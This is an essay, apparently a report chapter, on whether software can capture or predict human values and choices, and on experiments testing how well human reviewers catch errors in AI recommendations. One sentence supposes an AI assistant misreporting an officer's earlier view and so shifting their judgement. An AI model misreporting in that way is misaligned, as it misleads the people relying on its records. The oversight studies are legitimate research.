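Even a set of functions describes a person's values at only one time, and L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change those values. Someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, so they cannot assign it a number by imagining it. Becoming a parent may also alter what they care about most, so they would have to decide whether to use their current values or their later ones. Surveys of other parents can show how people like them tend to feel, but Paul objects that relying on these alone would leave their own point of view out of one of the most personal choices they will make. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become.

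In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew offered a way to calculate decisions even when people's future values are uncertain or will change. Someone who does not know how much they will value parenthood can assign a probability to each possibility, as they would with any other uncertainty. If their values will change, they can take a weighted average of the values of their present and future selves.

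Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a child is worth 3 to the present self and 9 to the future parent, while staying childless is worth 7 to the present self and 6 to the future childless self. If the present self gets a weight of 0.4 and the future self 0.6, the child is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6, and childlessness is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.4. With equal weights, the figures are 6.0 and 6.5, so childlessness scores higher. The answer switches when the present self's weight is 3/7, or about 0.43. Under Pettigrew's rule, then, changing values do not make calculation impossible, but the rule requires a common scale for different selves, and the answer may depend on weights that the person has to set.

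Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks that people usually acquire new values slowly and by effort, rather than through one momentous decision. A student may take a music class to learn to love music that still bores them. They have some sense that the music is worth loving but cannot yet appreciate why, and they know that their present reasons for taking the class are inadequate. Callard calls this aspiration. A function fitted to the student's current tastes would rank dropping the class above staying in it.

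The same could happen to an officer who wants to become a better judge of need. Software trained on their first 300 decisions would learn the habits they are trying to outgrow. A more sophisticated program might model how people's values develop, and even recommend the class. But it could not do the listening for the student, who on Callard's account makes the value their own through that effort.

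### Desires worth having

Charles Taylor objects that a calculation based on how strongly people want things leaves out their judgement of those wants. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he built on Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. In "weak evaluation", a person chooses between things they happen to want, such as a holiday in the north or the south. In "strong evaluation", they judge whether a desire is worthy, using contrasts such as brave and cowardly or generous and petty. Someone can reject a spiteful impulse because they think it should not count, without needing a stronger desire to outweigh it.

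Suppose the officer notices a wish to help the asthmatic child's mother because she was polite on the phone. Counting that wish even slightly in her favour would be a mistake, since it has no place in the decision. A formula can handle this by giving politeness no points. Taylor's argument therefore rules out functions that count every desire by its strength, but not functions designed to take the worth of desires into account.

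Taylor also argues that the words people find to say what matters to them can change what they care about, which is harder to build into a formula. An officer who starts to describe overcrowding as a loss of dignity rather than a lack of space may come to give it more weight. A questionnaire that asked for the officer's weights might therefore change them. A program could ask again later, but its questions would help form the officer's values as well as record them.

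### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished people from machines by separating choosing from deciding. Deciding, in his sense, is a kind of computation that a programmer can in principle hand to a machine. Choosing is the product of judgement, which draws on emotion and on a human life. Adding up the families' points is deciding, and settling how much illness should count is choosing.

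This describes the council's work well, but it does not prove that a machine could never reach the same results as a person with good judgement. Weizenbaum accepted that computers might make judicial or psychiatric decisions, and even get some right, but argued that they ought not to be given such work because they would reach their answers on grounds no human being should accept. His conclusion is about who may choose, and it would hold even if the machine's answers were excellent.

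### What each argument rules out

| Argument | One function | Every algorithm | Why a person should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvements (Chang) | Ruled out, if the judgements of the options are correct | Not ruled out: a set of functions gives the same pattern | Only a person can commit to a reason |
| Transformative experience (Paul) | Ruled out if it contains only present values | Not ruled out: Pettigrew's rule is one | The choice decides who they will become |
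| Aspiration (Callard) | Ruled out if it contains only present values | Not ruled out: a program could model learning | Nobody else can acquire the value for them |
| Strong evaluation (Taylor) | Ruled out if it counts desires only by strength | Not ruled out: designers can exclude unworthy desires | Judging desires helps to form them |
| Deciding and choosing (Weizenbaum) | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Some grounds for a decision are unacceptable, however good the result |

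To rule out every algorithm, a critic would have to find a value judgement that no algorithm could reproduce. Showing that one algorithm leaves something out is not enough, because a programmer can often add what is missing.

The reasons in the last column hold however well software performs, but they apply most directly to people choosing for themselves. The officer is choosing for two families, and neither gains much from the officer's personal growth. For the flat, the useful result is only that the software's ranking depends on which scale someone picked when reasonable scales disagree. The council should therefore know who picked the scale and be able to defend that choice to the family that loses.

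## Tests of how well models predict people's choices

Even if no single formula captures what people value, software may still predict what they will choose. Its accuracy varies widely, depending on whether it is predicting the choices of a crowd, a stranger in a laboratory or a particular officer choosing between two files.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 *Nature* paper *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript describes in plain English what a participant was told, what they saw and which keys they pressed. In one task, people choose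 repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the other 10%. Before each choice, Centaur took the transcript up to that point as input, including the person's earlier choices, and assigned a probability to each possible response. Its score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%.

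They also tested Centaur on tasks not in its training data. One was a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets rather than spaceships. Another had three options, whereas similar tasks in the training data had two or more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table gives the scores, with the typical probabilities in brackets.

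| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. This is strong evidence that human choices are not too free or too varied for one program to predict better than chance. But in these experiments someone had already listed the possible responses and described everything relevant. They didn't test whether Centaur could identify a relevant fact that no one had supplied, as the housing officer did when noticing that a grandmother could no longer manage the stairs.

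### The charge of taking a shortcut

People's choices tend to follow patterns, so a model might predict the next choice from earlier ones while ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform the psychologists' models on some tasks even without a description of them. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it had no record of earlier choices.

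Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and deleted everything except the participants' choices. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models on two of the four. In another test, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. If Centaur was following instructions, it should have predicted J every time, but it still predicted the participants' real choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

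The instruction to answer J is a questionable test, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who often pressed other keys, and a model that predicts that person well should ignore the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of what Liu and Ding removed.

When Centaur came out, Binz said that it "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reported on the news site The Debrief. Live Science later asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no reply when it published its article. Many of the same researchers later addressed the findings indirectly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They assembled a larger collection of experiments, Psych-201, and found that Centaur's extra training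 modestly improved its predictions on tasks it had not trained on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This shows that the training carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't show which information Centaur uses.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined what information such models use, testing smaller models trained on Psych-101 rather than Centaur. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and won with placeholders such as "some points", the models did slightly worse than chance. They did even worse when little but the choices remained. Choice history alone therefore does not explain the models' success in general, although it explains much of it on some tasks. The models did less well on 18 new experiments, where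 only three of the 14 models predicted choices better than the best model without training on Psych-101.

Even an accurate model may not reveal why people chose as they did. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who learned from rewards which of four options to choose. A language model trained on both their choices and their rewards assigned a typical probability of 68% to the option they chose next. A version trained without the rewards assigned 62%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The earlier choices contained some information about the rewards, since a player who keeps choosing the same option has probably been winning.

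Software could similarly predict the officer's decisions from patterns in old files without using the officer's reasons. It would fail when the patterns didn't match the reasons, as with the system that had learned to look for hospital paper.

### Copies of particular people

Centaur learns about a person only from one session of an experiment. Other researchers have built "digital twins", models that answer questions as a particular person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions in that person's place.

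The first version of this work became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. The accuracy is scaled this way because people are inconsistent, so it would be unfair to count every mismatch as the model's error.

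Scaling can also make a weak prediction look strong. In the current version, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report these results on 150 questions from a long-running American social survey:

| Method | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
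| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The scaled score of 92% is high, but a method that ignores all differences between people already gets 75%. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between that method and people's own consistency that the model closes. Given the interview and survey answers, the model closes about two thirds of the gap, or (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3).

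People's consistency is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

The personal details did not help when people played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The model tended to predict that people would act more like rational earners than they did. These results count against using an interview with the officer to predict what the officer will do.

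Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found weaker results across a wider range of situations. They built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. The twins' accuracy (1 minus the average error as a share of the scale) was 0.748, which was not significantly better than the 0.746 for models given only demographic details. Random answers scored 0.629. For a typical outcome, the correlation between twins and their humans was about 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

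Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the average answer to each question from each person's departure from that average. Some departures are noise, but when people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variance in departures was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to a person and a question, such as one person's unusual liking for jazz. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of this part, while a language model recovered about 10%.

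Richer descriptions and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, left most of it unexplained. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, but this requires other people's answers to the same question.

These results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues if personal information helps mainly when it is relevant to the question. Park's interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that their model recovered about a quarter of the specific part on questions about policies, but under 1% on most other topics. Differences between the language models may also partly explain the differing results.

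*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised exact accuracy modestly, from about 57% to 62%, by selecting the parts of a person's survey history that were relevant to each task. But when Binz and colleagues added participants' age, education, diagnoses and similar details to the Psych-201 transcripts, predictions of individual behaviour barely changed. They also found that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. A council that asked an ordinary chatbot to imitate its officer would therefore be using a tool not well suited to the job.

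### Averages, habits and turning points

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that digital twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about who differs from the average. They point out that researchers could shuffle a model's predictions among the participants without changing the average. Suppose 60 of 100 housing officers would give the flat to the family with the asthmatic child. A model that predicts 60% is right about the group, but if it cannot distinguish between the officers, its best prediction is that each of them would choose that family, which is wrong for 40 of them.

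Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, on types of opinion survey it had trained on, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Such a model could help a council estimate how residents would respond to a new points scale, but not how a particular family would.

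A person's routine choices are harder to predict, but each one is evidence about the next. The officer's 300 old decisions would probably predict decision 301 better than any personality questionnaire, if the new case resembled the old ones. Centaur's tests are closest to this situation, because the model is given the person's preceding choices in the same task.

Someone deciding whether to have a first child has made no earlier decisions of that kind for a model to learn from. The choice may also change their values, as Paul argued. Researchers can't ask them to make it again two weeks later to measure their consistency. High accuracy can also be misleading. If 3% of people change career in a given year, a model that predicts "no change" for everyone is right 97% of the time but misses everyone who does change.

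Studies of life events come closest to testing such predictions. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that used people's life histories to predict their next recorded event, such as finishing education or changing jobs. It correctly predicted both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time, more than double the rate of the next-best model, but all the models did worse for ages 20 to 30, when many such events occur. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports that hundreds of life outcomes were often hard to predict, even with many years of data on each person, and that machine learning did little better than a simple method. Many life events, such as illness, are not choices, so these studies do not directly measure how predictable a life-changing decision is.

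Allocating the flat may change the families' lives, but it is a routine choice for the officer, so software might predict it fairly well. None of these studies tested MacKay's claim that people can falsify a forecast they have read, because participants did not see the forecasts before choosing.

### People who defended choices they had not made

People's own explanations of their choices can be unreliable, so asking them is not a sure alternative when software cannot reliably tell what moved them. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues demonstrated this in 2005. In each trial, participants saw two photographs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them that photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

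*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between people's explanations for real and swapped choices in qualities such as certainty, detail and emotion.

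Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness". *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that later experiments found it with tastes, smells, and political and moral opinions, and that in some of them people's preferences shifted towards the choice they wrongly believed they had made. An AI assistant that misreported the officer's earlier view could therefore change the officer's mind as well as the record.

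These experiments do not show that people never know their own reasons. Choosing between two strangers' faces has no consequences, and few people expect an experimenter to swap the photographs. How often people notice a change also varies a lot. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly moved people's questionnaire answers by an average of more than half the scale. When discussing the altered answers, participants corrected 61% of them, often assuming they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also found evidence, partly from changes in pupil size, that people can register a swap without reporting it.

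The experiments undermine the assumption that a fluent and sincere explanation reveals what caused a choice. The officer, for example, may give excellent reasons for "medical urgency" that played no part in accepting it. But authorship also depends on what the officer is prepared to stand behind now. Moran's account allows that the officer could still make the rule their own by testing those reasons and deciding to keep it.

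The council could use a version of the swap to check whether this has happened. A colleague could show the officer a copy of the policy in which an illness earns 25 points instead of 35, ask the officer to defend that figure, and reveal the change afterwards. An officer who had really weighed illness against waiting time should object, because at 25 points the flat would go to the other family.

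## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Showing the officer an altered points scale is a small test of whether they would catch an error. Researchers have run similar tests on thousands of people. They gave participants AI recommendations, some of which were wrong, and compared the participants' results with those of people or AI working alone.

### People and AI, together and alone

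*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The analysis expressed these differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

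The shortfall was 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination was ahead by 0.19, but with only 34 such results, this gain could be due to chance. The difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. If the same difference held in the housing office, AI would help the officer more with drafting the policy than with ranking families.

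Whether people or the AI did the task better mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

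Most of the AI systems in these experiments predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which hinted that the shortfall was disappearing. But newer studies show it again. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

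These averages do not show why combinations fall short. People may accept bad advice or reject good advice, and overseers need different help with each error.

### Showing people the model's top two answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and ability to detect deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 paid participants without special expertise also answered the questions.

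After Xu and colleagues dropped one test that was too easy for the model, the model was right on 68.9% of the remaining questions, and a majority vote of the volunteers was right on 49.9%. The researchers then chose between the model's answer and the volunteers' answer according to how confident each was. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The volunteers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, doing no better than chance on the deception questions.

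The next test used 191 questions on which the model was least confident, and 122 of these counted toward the final results. Some volunteers answered alone. Others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In a third condition, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, gave a volunteer those on which it had low confidence, and assembled the final answer.

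| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Volunteers alone | 28.4% |
| Volunteers who saw the model's top two answers | 38.3% |
| Volunteers and model, with the question split up | 26.3% |
| Model alone | 37.7% |

Seeing the top two answers raised the volunteers' accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly (p = 0.006). On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213). About two thirds of the overall gain came from the 38% of questions on which the model was right.

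Xu and colleagues attribute this to overreliance. They found that volunteers tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and used the suggestions to avoid checking tedious questions for themselves. But volunteers did not become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and a study this small could have missed a real improvement. The results are stronger evidence that the suggestions did little to help people catch errors than that they made people worse at catching them.

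Splitting up the questions raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents, but produced no correct answers on the 17 questions about deception. The model's smaller questions covered the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A housing system could similarly ask the officer about every medical letter without asking whether the system is unfair to families who move often.

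### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The EU AI Act relies on human overseers partly to protect people's fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers provide this protection (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

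First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then received money in a game and decided how much to pay back. Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

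About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not reduce bias over nationality. The generic AI instead led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

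This happened even though the professionals often went against the AI's recommendations. They chose the applicant it preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant two grades higher, and most would have earned more by always following it. A biased system can therefore do harm without automation bias, because a small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of decisions, changes who gets jobs and loans.

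EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers who have no particular reason to prevent discrimination. Their pay rewarded only good predictions, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two (91% against 85% in the hiring task). In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer who told overseers to look for discrimination and rewarded them for finding it might get better results.

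### Wrong advice to doctors

Wrong advice can mislead even doctors, who have the expertise and the motive to catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

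Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This is the average across all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

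No group in this trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from one group missing good advice rather than from the bad advice doing harm. An older American trial with 457 clinicians did measure their accuracy without AI, and it shows that bad advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. They correctly diagnosed 73.0% of cases of acute respiratory failure on their own, and systematically biased AI predictions reduced this by 11.3 percentage points, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

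### Testing the remedies

In trials with doctors, warnings about particular recommendations and reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed both produced clear gains. The evidence on explanations is mixed, and making doctors fully responsible had no measurable effect. The trials described here do not show how much it helps to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, or to plant errors for them to catch.

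Explanations often make people more accurate without making them better at catching errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

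Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors, but some of their results do not support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those without it. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The reasoning still showed a benefit in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect in the cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong.

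*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations improved people's use of advice overall, but people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. In an experiment described by Digital Health Insights, lay people diagnosed skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right but reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, the largest fall caused by any kind of support. The effect may depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people with explanations recovered from the most AI errors in one task and the fewest in another, though the differences in the second were not significant.

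An explanation may be most useful when it makes the answer quicker to check. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they did this, for instance by narrowing a long text down to one specific idea. An officer reviewing a ranking can look up the source if the explanation says "based on a letter dated March 2023", but "high medical need" only supports the ranking.

*Warnings* tell people which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence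 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The lights also add a second opinion from other AI systems, which helps only if those systems detect errors the first one missed. They may be better at finding errors that researchers have inserted than mistakes that language models tend to share.

Only one form of *accountability* helped. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 licensed doctors in four equal groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis, and could then revise their own if the two differed. The groups received different statements about who was responsible for the result.

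| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points, not significant |
| Doctor and AI developers equally responsible | 49.6% | −9.6 points, not significant |
| Reminders when doctor and AI disagreed | 71.7% | +12.5 points |

This gives a council less reason to expect that declaring officers responsible for every offer will make them more careful. Reminders look much more promising, but the trial does not show that they help people catch the AI's errors. Doctors who received them agreed with the AI more and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may simply have accepted more good advice. A reminder triggered by disagreement also never appears when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

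*Deciding first* should stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer, but all four groups in Liu and Wu's trial made a diagnosis before seeing that answer, so the trial cannot measure the effect of deciding first. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which interfaces that encourage critical thinking reduced overreliance, but not all such interfaces ask people to decide first. Even an officer who has decided independently may later count the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled.

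Reliance on AI advice is easier to measure when people decide before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, separately for right and wrong advice. A council that recorded officers' first choices could do the same, and so tell whether an officer who agrees with the ranking was persuaded by it.

The two trials that planted errors used them only for measurement. To test whether planted errors also keep officers alert, researchers would have to plant them in some officers' work for several weeks, then compare how many of the system's real errors those officers and their colleagues caught. The council can use test files to measure how much its officers miss, but should not assume that the files also keep them alert.

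### From the laboratory to the office

Most participants worked for a few hours at most, and their mistakes had no serious consequences for other people. Some may have taken less care than they would at work, while others may have taken more because they knew researchers were testing them. Paid online volunteers may also differ from professionals. In *AutoAnalysis*, these volunteers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. Such short experiments also cannot detect the loss of skill that may come from months of daily AI use.

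The error rates were often artificial too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Someone who meets an error in every third or fourth case has a chance to become suspicious, and has much more reason to keep looking than an officer who meets one a month.

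The models also made more mistakes than the best ones available in late 2026. Fewer mistakes are good for applicants, but they make it harder for reviewers to improve the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer catches 40% of a system's wrong rankings and mistakenly changes 2% of its correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 files.

| Wrong rankings by the system | Caught by the officer | Correct rankings spoiled | Wrong after review |
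|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 14 | 194 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The officer is equally skilled in each row. Review removes a third of the worst system's errors, barely changes the number from the middle one, and more than doubles the number from the best. The officer would have to override much more selectively to be useful with the best system, or review only files that something else had flagged as doubtful.

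In all these experiments, researchers could count errors because they knew the right answers, but there is no established right answer to a question like whether a child's asthma should take priority over six years of waiting.

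## Experiments and surveys on ownership of AI-assisted work

When a task has no right answer, researchers can still ask people whether a result feels like their own, and compare that result with what similar people produce without AI.

### Signing the AI's postcard

In July 2022, Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine that they were visiting New York and to prepare four postcards to a friend (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Participants wrote one card themselves, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 card, chose another from a set of three, and accepted the last unchanged. They then posted all four cards on a website, where they filled in a blank author field.

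Participants tended to say afterwards that the AI's texts belonged to the AI. Yet for each kind of AI-written card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most gave their own name. Editing a card made people feel more in control than just receiving one, but it did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

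In December 2022, the researchers gave 96 other people two finished postcards each. They told participants that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose the author from a list that included the AI, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited the ghostwriter. Participants credited the AI much more often than in the first study, which suggests that many people in that study left it out because the blank field did not prompt them to mention it. But the studies also differed in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole increase.

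The name on a postcard also identifies the sender, so people may sign a card without claiming to have written the text. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a signature reveals little about whether the signer feels ownership of the text than that people want to hide their use of AI.

### What makes the work feel like one's own

Draxler's participants had little control over the AI's text. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor that gives writers more. It offers help only when the writer asks, one sentence at a time, and shows each suggestion in grey until the writer accepts it. In autumn 2025, 176 people used it to write three texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. For half the participants, the editor also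 adapted its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing.

The table shows how the two AI-assisted texts differed from the email, and the effect of the adaptation. Participants rated ownership and mental effort on seven-point scales. The ownership score averages their answers about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text.

| Measure | Proposal with ordinary suggestions | Cover letter with Emma | Effect of adapting to the writer's style |
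|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental effort | −0.88 | −0.91 | No significant effect |
| Share of the text from AI | 31% | 28% | +5 percentage points |

People felt less ownership of the AI-assisted text even though they had asked for every suggestion and could reject any of them. Some of the drop may come from the tasks, because the unassisted text was always an email and people may feel closer to an email than to a proposal for an invented project.

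The researchers assigned the style adaptation at random, so that comparison is more secure. But only the people who received the adaptation had to supply a writing sample, and contributing it may have made the result feel more like theirs. In Draxler's first study, everyone supplied samples, but only half received text from a model trained on them, and the two halves felt similar ownership. That would make sense if contributing material matters more than receiving text in one's own style, but groups of 15 are too small to settle the question.

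Adapting the suggestions also led people to use more AI text while feeling that more of the result was theirs, so felt ownership is a poor measure of how much a person contributed. If an assistant learned to write like the housing officer, the officer might be prouder of a policy that contained less of their own work.

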